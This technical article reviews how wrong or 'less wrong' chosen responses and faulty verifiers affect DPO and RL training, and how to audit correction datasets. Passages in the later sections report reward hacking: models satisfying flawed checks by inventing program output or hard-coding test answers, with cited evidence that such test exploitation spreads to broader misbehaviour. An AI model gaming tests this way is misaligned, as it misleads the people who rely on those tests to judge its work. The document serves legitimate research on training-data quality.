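| No preference training | 12.7 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.0 | 56.1 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.3 | 56.6 |

With UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while worsening the rejected response from "high" to "worst" added only 2.9.

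The first of those comparisons also widens the gap between the responses, so the researchers built more datasets to separate the two effects. Increasing the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 reward points while keeping the chosen responses identical added 0.8 points on AlpacaEval. Improving the chosen responses by about 3 reward points added 7.1 points when the gap was nearly constant.

The low-over-worst pairs from Open Assistant 2 lowered the average by about a point. Most of the loss was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score fell from 74.3 to 66.5. Every Open Assistant 2 combination lowered the IFEval score, so poor chosen responses were only part of the cause.

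### Controlling whether the chosen response becomes more likely

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing the training objective instead of the data. In their hypothetical example, a model whose answers rate 9 out of 10 gets worse if it starts writing more answers like the ones rated 8 in its training data, and DPO doesn't control whether that happens.

Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), takes the change in each response's own probability into account. Let $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero before training and positive once a response has become more likely. The two main versions of the loss are

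$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l)),
\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y_w)) - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l)) .
$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. The table shows the losses for two possible outcomes of training with β = 0.1 (lower is better).

| Change in log-probability | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
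|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen +10, rejected −10 | 0.127 | −0.462 | −0.150 |
| Chosen −10, rejected −30 | 0.127 | −0.222 | −0.612 |

DPO gives the same loss whether training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, or makes both less likely, provided the gap between their log-probabilities is the same. APO-zero favours the first outcome and APO-down the second. APO-down suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

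The experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly fit this reasoning. In the off-policy judge dataset, most chosen responses came from weaker models. APO-down raised the MixEval-Hard score by 2.70 points at its best checkpoint and 0.64 on average, while APO-zero raised it by 0.80 at best and lowered it by 1.99 on average. On the CLAIR pairs, where a stronger model had revised every chosen response, APO-zero gave the 7.65-point gain and APO-down lowered the score at every checkpoint. On a later version of the benchmark, the two methods' best checkpoints for the off-policy data scored nearly the same, so APO-down's advantage on that data is less certain than the harm it did on CLAIR.

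A real dataset contains both kinds of pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and choosing the objective pair by pair, but leave this to future work. In the `best = -1` case, APO-down also lowers the probability of both wrong functions without showing the model a right one, so the freed probability may go to some other wrong function.

### Whether the two findings conflict

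The studies by Geng and Pan used the same starting model, but Geng concludes that weak chosen responses can be good enough, while Pan concludes that the chosen response matters most. Much of this disagreement arises because they compared different things. Geng mainly shows that training on weak pairs beats no preference training, and Pan mainly shows that better chosen responses beat worse ones. Pan's own data support both findings for UltraFeedback, where even the low-over-worst pairs doubled the AlpacaEval score.

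Differences between the benchmarks explain some of the rest. Going from "low" to "best" chosen responses in UltraFeedback added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval. AlpacaEval is one of 11 tests in Geng's average, so the same effect would look much smaller in that average. Pan's gaps may also all have been large enough that widening them hardly mattered, but this is hard to check because the two teams scored quality on different scales.

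Studies still reach different conclusions about whether improving the chosen response is worthwhile once it is as good as the model's own. For someone building a preference dataset, the safest conclusion is that a pair whose chosen response is wrong, but less wrong than the rejected one, can be better than no pair, and that a correct answer is worth substituting when one is easy to get.

Geng's result is also hard to apply to individual pairs, because knowing that one model is better on average doesn't show which of two wrong answers is less wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used known answers to check seven datasets that paired responses from a larger and a smaller model. The larger model was right more often in every dataset, but exactly one response was correct in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In most pairs, both were wrong. Training on one dataset, from a family of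 search agents, lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

### Training can exaggerate whatever the pairs share

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues measured quality only by the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
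|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 over another with 3 | 6.1 |

In the second row, the model never saw a training response with more than three headings, but it learned to write far more, turning nearly every word into a heading. This is good evidence that DPO can take a model past its chosen responses, which is what a builder hopes for from less-wrong pairs. It is also a warning, because 81 headings is far more than a user would want. The pairs trained the model to write more headings, and nothing in them indicated where to stop.

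The same thing may happen with a difference that the builder never noticed. After training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so the pairs may have favoured the less safe behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from Llama 3B and 1B also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak.

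Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that such side effects are common when the same two models write every pair. Suppose that a fraction $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones have some feature, such as bold text. Someone who guessed the label from that feature alone would be right with probability

$$
\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert .
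$$

They derive this for responses written independently, but it also holds for corrections because it depends only on the two overall frequencies. Suppose 60% of originals ended with a question like the one GPT-4-turbo removed from the Paris answer, and only 10% of corrections did. The absence of a question would then identify the correction 75% of the time, and the model could reduce its loss considerably by learning to stop asking questions. CLAIR's small edits leave fewer such differences, but a reviser's habits can still appear throughout the dataset.

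Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on only the formatting of responses to maths prompts. It distinguished chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Training results were correspondingly poor. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.14 points on average when trained on data written by pairs of models from one family, but gained 4.80 from its original dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models.

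This contradicts Geng's finding that the 3B-over-1.5B pairs matched the original data for the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The studies used different model sizes and training settings, so it is unclear why the results differ. Curci and colleagues also did not remove the formatting differences to see whether the scores recovered. But they found that drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models they trained.

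A single less-wrong pair can be ambiguous in the same way. Changing `best = 0` to `best = -1` could mean "start from a lower number", which, taken further, leads to the correct choice of minus infinity. It could also mean "start from whatever number the test expects", which leads to writing test answers into the code. The pair supports both readings equally, and which one the model learns may depend on what the other pairs in the dataset have in common. If most of the corrections were accepted by a visible test, the model could plausibly learn the second.

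### Right and wrong answers in every combination

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compared all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Nemotron-4B wrote solutions to 3,500 maths problems, and the researchers trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs of each type. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths before this training.

All four kinds of preference pair raised the maths score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong did best and wrong over wrong did worst, which supports preferring a right answer when one is available. The scores on science and engineering questions were even closer together, from 56.63% for wrong over right to 57.26% for right over wrong.

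Surprisingly, even wrong-over-right pairs helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. A solution can reason well and make a mistake at the end, so a pair with the "wrong" order may still favour better reasoning. But since every combination helped, including right over right, some of the gain may come from training on this kind of maths solution, whatever the labels. The four combinations also differed so little that repeating the experiment might change their order. The result suggests that a few reversed pairs in a maths dataset may do little harm, but it doesn't justify leaving known ones in, especially for short factual answers, where there is little reasoning to learn from.

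A separate experiment used only the pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as scored by a judge model. On hard maths problems, 5,000 such pairs gave about the same result as the full 16,500. A builder can therefore drop many pairs with small or doubtful differences.

### A rule for each kind of pair

These results suggest the following rule, although nobody has tested the whole rule on correction data. It applies when a reviewer or a reliable check has marked each response as right or wrong.

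| Chosen over rejected | What to do |
|---|---|
| Right over wrong | Keep |
| Less wrong over wrong | Repair if possible; otherwise keep only a clear improvement of a kind worth exaggerating |
| Wrong over right | Swap the labels, or drop |
| Both right | Keep only if the chosen response is better for a stated reason |

Pairs that prefer a right answer over a wrong one need the least thought, but the builder should still watch the probability of the chosen responses during training. If it falls sharply, the pairs may be suppressing good answers, as the 72B Qwen responses seem to have done, and APO-zero is an alternative to DPO.

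When the chosen response is less wrong than the rejected one but still wrong, the first step is to try to fix it. The reviewer's counterexample shows what is wrong, and a check that wasn't used in the repair can test the new version. For the largest-integer function, replacing `best = -1` with `best = numbers[0]` takes seconds and gives a pair in which the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong.

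If repair fails, the builder can compare the correction with several new answers from the model being trained. A correction may be better than the poor answer it replaced but still worse than what the model usually writes. In that case, it is better to drop the pair or train on it with APO-down. The builder needs to repeat this comparison if they later use the dataset for a stronger model.

The size of the improvement matters too. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), which trained models entirely on pairs of wrong answers, recommends keeping pairs with larger gaps in score. An unrepaired `best = -1` would not meet this standard, because it fixes so few lists. Nor would preferring *z* = 0.7 to *z* = 2.6 when the solution is about 0.30, unless the working is also better, because a numerically closer answer doesn't show that the method improved.

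A better candidate for keeping is a long answer in which the reviser fixed the main error and left a minor one. If the Paris correction had the right restaurant count but gave the share as 50% instead of 60%, the pair would still favour reading the table correctly. The builder can then consider whether exaggerating the difference between the two answers would make the model count more carefully, which would be welcome, or just add more remarks about culinary capitals.

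In a wrong-over-right pair, the reviser spoiled a correct answer, so swapping the labels produces a right-over-wrong pair with no extra work. Reversed pairs made the model worse in Geng's controls, which is a good reason not to leave these pairs as they are. Swapping also helps slightly by putting some of the reviser's habits on the rejected side, which makes those habits a less reliable clue to the label. If the reviewer is unsure that the original was right, dropping the pair is safer.

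The patch that returns the last number needs the same treatment, even though `best = 0` is also wrong. Swapping the labels produces a pair in which the preferred code is less wrong than the rejected code but still wrong, so the pair must meet the conditions for keeping pairs of that type.

When the original answer and the correction are both right, the builder needs a reason other than correctness to prefer one, such as a clearer explanation or a more direct answer to the question. Without such a reason, a model trained on the pair can only learn the reviser's habits from it. The simplest option is to drop the pair, but the builder can also keep one of the answers and pair it with a damaged copy of itself.

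In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) built training data by having models insert factual errors, faulty logic or invented details into good answers. They trained with KTO, which uses responses marked good or bad individually instead of in pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 42.4% to 60.2%, and its maths scores also rose. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the same test rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, but its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 68.5% to 62.9%, and both of its maths scores fell. A builder who tries this should therefore test more than the skill that the inserted errors target. It is also worth checking whether a simple classifier can spot the damaged copies from their style, since the model in training could learn the same shortcut.

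## Predicting what the remaining errors do in training

Some wrong corrections get past every check and reviewer. The harm they do in training depends partly on how many there are and whether they have something in common.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. With random errors, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. With systematic errors, that chance also depends on a feature of the prompt or answer, such as its format or a particular word.

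A reviewer who sometimes clicks on the wrong response adds errors that are close to random. A script that checks only whether the number of Paris restaurants matches the table makes systematic errors, because it accepts every invented remark about the restaurants. Suppose each source produces 500 bad pairs in a dataset of 10,000. The misclicks favour many different faults, and probably many more pairs penalise each fault than favour it. The script's 500 errors all favour invented details, and there may be few other pairs that penalise them.

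### Robust DPO and its assumptions

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt the DPO loss to random errors. They assume that every label has the same probability $e$ of being the wrong way round, whatever the prompt and responses, and that $e$ is below one half. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss is

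$$
\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e} .
$$

To see why this works, take a pair whose correctly labelled loss is $\mathcal{L}$. The dataset shows it correctly with probability $1-e$ and swapped with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

$$
(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)\mathcal{L} - e\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)\mathcal{L}' - e\mathcal{L}}{1-2e} = \mathcal{L} .
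$$

The $\mathcal{L}'$ terms cancel, which leaves the loss for the correct label. The pair in the earlier DPO example had a loss of 0.626, and swapping its labels would give 0.765. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 0.580 when the label is right and 0.811 when it is wrong. The average over 80% right and 20% wrong labels is 0.626 again.

Correcting for flipped labels makes training noisier. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of flipped labels, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean labels when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

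The builder also needs to know $e$. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in the theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Cross-validation won't reveal a systematic error if the validation labels come from the same reviser and check as the training labels.

Even with the right value of $e$, the correction doesn't suit a wrong correction that a check accepts every time. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the bracket in the DPO loss, so that it measures how strongly the model has come to favour the chosen response. Swapping the labels adds exactly $m$ to the loss, so the corrected loss simplifies to

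$$
\hat{\mathcal{L}} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m .
$$

The second term adds a constant push towards each pair's label, whether the label is right or wrong. The ordinary push starts at a strength of 0.5 and fades as the model learns the label. With $e$ at 20%, the corrected push starts at 0.83 and never falls below 0.33. If the errors are random, the extra pushes from right labels outweigh those from wrong labels on similar pairs. But if every pair of some kind has the same wrong label, there are no right labels to counteract the extra pushes, and robust DPO keeps pushing the model the wrong way after ordinary DPO's push would have faded.

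A formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) leads to the same conclusion. If the data favours one response over another with probability $q$, the DPO loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose careful judges would prefer the first response 90% of the time, so the best value of $m$ is 2.2. Random flips at a rate of 20% reduce $q$ to 74% and $m$ to about 1.0, which is still in the right direction but weaker. Robust DPO in effect recovers the original 90% as (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. If a check always accepts the wrong response, $q$ for that response is 1, and the same calculation gives 1.33, which is not a valid probability.

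Robust DPO also has nothing to correct in a pair like `best = -1` over `best = 0`, because the label is right even though the chosen response is wrong.

### Inferring which labels are wrong

Newer methods try to work out which labels to distrust instead of assuming a single flip rate. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own preference during training as evidence. It compares $m$ for each pair with a running average over recent pairs. A pair well above the average gets mostly the ordinary DPO loss, and a pair well below it gets mostly the loss with the labels reversed. For pairs near the average, a third loss discourages a strong preference either way. The first part of training uses plain DPO because the model's preferences mean little at that stage.

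In their main robustness test, Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 5% to 30% of pairs. They then used 80 questions to compare a small model trained on this data with PLC-DPO against one trained on the unswapped data with plain DPO. The PLC-DPO model won 66.9% of comparisons when 5% of pairs were swapped and 61.9% when 30% were. Its best result, 71.3%, came with 20% swapped, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. They also tested ties and human disagreement, but not a reviser that repeats one kind of mistake.

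They acknowledge that the method may do worse when the model in training and its reference copy share systematic errors. That could easily happen with corrections. If the model assigns high probability to an invented detail, its predictions will soon match the wrong label, and the method will reinforce that label. The method could also treat a correct label as flipped when the correction repairs something to which the model assigns high probability.

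Qu and colleagues instead learn weights for the training pairs that keep the model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. They too tested their method on randomly flipped labels. If the model prefers the same wrong answer under both wordings, its preferences are stable, so this signal wouldn't expose the mistake.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be right. This helps when some annotators are careless. But a dataset with one reviser and one check effectively has a single annotator, and knowing its average reliability does little to identify the prompts on which it always fails.

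*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a method for image generators, deals with systematic errors more directly. It calculates the loss on machine-made labels for the whole dataset. For a small sample that also has human labels, it calculates the loss with each set of labels and adds the difference to the total. If the sample is random and the human labels are right, the result is correct on average, whatever pattern the machine's errors follow.

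The method's weakness is its small sample. With 200 human labels in a dataset of 10,000, each disagreement counts 50 times, and a mistake that affects 1% of pairs would appear in the sample about twice. The experiments covered only image models, so the method's value for text is unknown.

### When a model can learn to satisfy a faulty check

Most of the evidence on systematic errors comes from reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own answers during training. It writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a common training method, the advantage of answer $i$ is

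$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} ,
$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the group has no effect.

Random errors do little damage in this setting. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks and reversed all the test results for a group with a fixed probability. At 15% noise, the share of programs that passed all their tests peaked at 81.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise. The average test score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run's at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% noise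 allows a loss of 2.9 points.

Reversing a group's results also reverses its advantages, so with noise rate $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, the same factor as in robust DPO. At 20% noise, the average advantage still has the right sign and 60% of its clean size. Reversing results for individual answers instead of whole groups did more damage, lowering the final score by about 2 points at only 10% noise, although those runs used just two random seeds. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt was used, and they note that this doesn't represent a check that always misses the same errors.

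Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such blind spots. They trained models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known, and added one fault at a time to the check. The table's accuracy figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning. With a perfect check, accuracy reached 85.6%.

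| Fault in the check | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

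The models could avoid the format that the check wrongly rejected, and the rewards then became accurate again. With false acceptances, they learned to produce whatever the check wrongly accepted. In the run where the check accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so rewards were equal within nearly every group and learning stopped.

The two keywords had different effects because of what the model wrote around them. With "Certainly", it opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but with "python", it wrote a program and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

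The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the check accepted very few wrong answers at first. In another comparison, a check that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse. A check that accepted errors on both sides led only to a stall, even though it was wrong more often.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also describe an intermediate case that resembles wrong corrections more closely than keywords do, in which researchers replaced correct reference answers in maths problems with a model's own wrong answers. Training didn't collapse, but the average score over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A method for correcting noisy rewards failed on these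 errors even when given the true error rates.

### An experiment with the original and extended MBPP tests

The faults in those experiments were artificial. Zhang, whose results on frontier judges came up earlier, measured the effect of natural gaps in an existing test suite. The short Python tasks come from a set called MBPP, and their hundred or so extra tests come from an extension called MBPP+. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in two sets of runs. One set rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other used only the extra tests to decide the reward. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

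On 292 tasks held out from training, the model trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the model trained without them (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The interval is within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. But training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points, so if the true difference were near the top of the interval, training without the extra tests would lose roughly a third of that gain.

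The runs on the original, weaker tests collected 8.37 points more training reward, but this brought almost no improvement on held-out tasks. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought that the weaker tests produced a better model.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs in the first model's runs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. The others mostly failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the interval is wide (36% to 61%) because the failures cluster in a few tasks. The estimate fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program.

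A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false acceptances. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to such programs during training. On tasks where the audit had found at least one such program, 45.9% of rewards went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

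The effect on ability may be small because correct programs and wrong ones that pass get the same reward, so when a group contains both, the reward doesn't favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the reward did favour programs that failed them. Even so, the share of false acceptances hardly changed during training. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so Zhang suggests that the weak tests let existing mistakes through without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

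Two other small models gave similar results for the audit and the share of wrong code, and false acceptances did not grow in runs twice as long. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so a more capable model on longer tasks could still learn to exploit the gaps.

### The SWE-Gym audit

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger study of more realistic tasks. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues used to train agents, in which hidden tests decide whether each patch earns a reward. They looked for tests that accept wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones.

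The researchers collected 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests. Two language models judged each patch, and the researchers counted it as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined. The two models agreed that the remaining 36.6% were correct. The rule misses incomplete fixes, which would make 26.1% too low. However, when two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other only 12.

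The opposite fault was even more common. In 55% of the tasks that the models judged, at least one test rejected a correct fix, usually because it required something the issue didn't mention. One issue in the data library pandas called for a deprecation warning but didn't specify its text, and the hidden test passed only if the warning used the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence received a reward, and four others failed only because of the wording.

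The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks of similar difficulty, with three random seeds per set. The table gives the share of held-out tasks each model solved on two benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
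| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes gained 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. Dropping the tasks the model never solved did not have the same benefit. Many of those tasks had faulty tests, but they had almost no effect on training because no attempt earned a reward. The faulty tasks that affected training were those the model sometimes solved, like the pandas one.

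This result seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiments, where false rejections only slowed learning. The difference may be that the arithmetic model could easily switch to an accepted format, while a coding agent can't deduce an unstated requirement from the issue, so the tests reward patches that match it by luck. A correction check that requires a reference answer's wording could have the same effect, because the accepted corrections would differ from the rejected ones in wording rather than quality.

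The extra tests in the last row of the table caught a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. Adding them changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. This isn't good evidence that wrong patches are harmless, because the tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and most wrong patches still earned a reward. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches (as SWE-ABS showed for SWE-bench Verified), so the scores might not rise even if a model started to write fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues mention another 2026 project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from strengthening tests on 4,889 tasks, although it ran each experiment only once.

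### From reinforcement learning to fixed preference pairs

We can't predict the effect of wrong corrections in DPO directly from these experiments, because reinforcement learning has a feedback loop that a fixed preference dataset lacks. When a model in reinforcement learning happens to write an answer that the check wrongly accepts, the reward makes it more likely to write that answer again and be rewarded again. If only 1% of the pairs in a fixed dataset favour a certain mistake, that share stays at 1% however the model changes, so a sudden collapse like the one with "python" seems less likely.

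The loop can return elsewhere in the process, though. A reviser that retries until it passes a faulty check is already searching for answers that the check wrongly accepts. Methods like SynPO, which use the newly trained model to make the next round of data, can also amplify a mistake across rounds.

Fixed pairs may be worse in other ways. Zhang's models already made the mistakes that passed the weak tests, but a reviser is often a different model and can introduce mistakes that the model in training never made. A GRPO group may contain a correct answer that earns the same reward as the wrong one, but a preference pair has only one chosen response, so if that response is wrong, nothing in the pair supports a right one. DPO can also greatly exaggerate a small difference that many pairs share, as the section-heading experiment showed.

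Random flips may be more harmful in preference training too. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which adding 10 percentage points of label noise could reduce win rates by tens of points. Win rates exaggerate small differences in quality, so this drop isn't comparable with a loss of 1 or 2 points on Python tasks. But the result is a reason not to assume that DPO tolerates as much noise as reinforcement learning.

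The most direct evidence on wrong chosen responses comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers as chosen and rejected responses. Even pairs with a wrong answer chosen over a right one improved maths scores slightly. On science and engineering questions, using a wrong answer as the rejected response raised scores by about half a point, while using a right answer as the chosen response raised them by less than 0.2. These differences are small. The wrong answers were also ordinary samples from a model, and the experiment didn't control whether their errors shared a cause, so it can't show what happens when thousands of chosen responses contain the same kind of error.

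Nobody appears to have published that test for corrections. A builder could run a small version by training the same model on three datasets with the same prompts:

- The first contains only corrections that passed both the usual check and a much stronger one, or that someone has repaired.
- The second contains whatever the usual check accepted, including the wrong corrections.
- The third is a copy of the first with randomly chosen labels swapped, as many as there are wrong corrections in the second.

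If the second model does worse than the third, the shared pattern in the errors matters more than their number. The evaluation needs held-out criteria, and it has to test for the specific mistakes as well as overall quality, because a model could become much more likely to invent details about restaurants without scoring lower on a maths benchmark.

Zhang's audit is easier to adapt. Before making the full dataset, the builder samples several corrections for each type of prompt and runs both the usual check and a stronger one on them. The share of accepted corrections that fail the stronger check shows which types of prompt will contribute the most wrong ones. If wrong corrections are as concentrated in a few types as errors were in MBPP, improving the check for those types would remove a large part of them. The audit can't show how much harm the rest would do. On held-out tasks where the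 audit had predicted weak tests, Zhang's first model scored 1.6 points higher after training on the extra tests, but the second scored 1.4 points lower.

### Honest mistakes and exploited tests

A model can also pass a test by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code or ending the program before the test can fail. Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who showed that a model that learns to exploit its tests can then misbehave much more broadly. If wrong corrections had the same effect, even a few might be dangerous.

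Honest mistakes may affect training differently. A program that cheats shows the model how to get credit without doing the task, whereas a program with an ordinary bug looks like a failed attempt. Zhang searched the falsely accepted MBPP programs for signs of cheating and found none. All 55 wrong programs for the most persistent error were different from one another, so the model hadn't settled on a single trick. But Zhang didn't test whether training on these programs led to other misbehaviour, so the distinction is plausible but not established.

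The distinction can also be hard to draw, since `best = -1` could be either. A builder who finds that a correction was written to match the test should remove it even if it is better than the original response. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the examples used to fine-tune six models contained test exploitation. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four exploited the tests little or not at all.

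## Auditing and reporting the quality of a correction dataset

Someone who downloads a correction dataset can read the pairs, but usually can't see which corrections the builder threw away, which checks the rest passed, or how often those checks were wrong. The builder can supply most of this by auditing a random sample and publishing the counts.

### Choosing and checking the sample

The audit starts by stating in writing whether each pair is meant to show that the chosen response is correct, that it is better than the rejected one, or both. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compared anonymous responses by a stated criterion that put correctness first and counted length, fluency and formatting only between otherwise equal responses. Annotators could also answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". An audit of corrections should split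 that last option, because it combines a definite verdict that both responses are wrong with an annotator's inability to judge.

The sample should cover every type of prompt and level of difficulty. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, a language model labelled each prompt with one of 12 task types and a difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard". Types such as editing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of the prompts in the general-purpose datasets. A simple random sample of 400 would therefore contain about 8 to 24 editing prompts, too few to measure an error rate. The builder can review extra editing prompts, but then has to weight the results:

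$$
w = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\, w_h .
$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of corrections in group $h$, $N$ is the number in the whole dataset, and $w_h$ is the share of wrong corrections in the group's sample. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 corrections for easy prompts and 1,000 for hard ones. The builder reviews 200 of each and finds 10 wrong in the easy group and 50 in the hard group. The unweighted share of wrong corrections is 60 out of 400, or 15%, but the weighted share is 7%.

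An auditor can estimate the overall error rate most efficiently by reviewing more examples from groups that are large or have error rates close to 50%. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* to audit 33,403 species labels from wildlife cameras in Kenya. They estimated the error rate to within 2 percentage points after a median of 603 reviews, while an earlier method needed 4,021. Both methods give an interval that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. An ordinary margin of error doesn't have this property, so a dataset builder who keeps reviewing until the share of wrong corrections looks low will tend to report too low a figure. The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance.

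Each sampled correction then goes through a held-out check. If reviewers can't examine the whole sample, they should examine every correction on which the held-out and original checks disagree, and a random share of those on which they agree, since both checks may miss the same error. The weighting formula still applies, with agreement and disagreement as the groups.

The SWE-Gym audit shows why both flagged and cleared cases need review. Zhang and colleagues used two language models to find tests that rejected correct fixes. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 test assertions that the models had flagged, without knowing the models' verdicts, and they both confirmed only 33 of them. In a random sample of 79 tasks that the audit had cleared, 2 had a faulty test.

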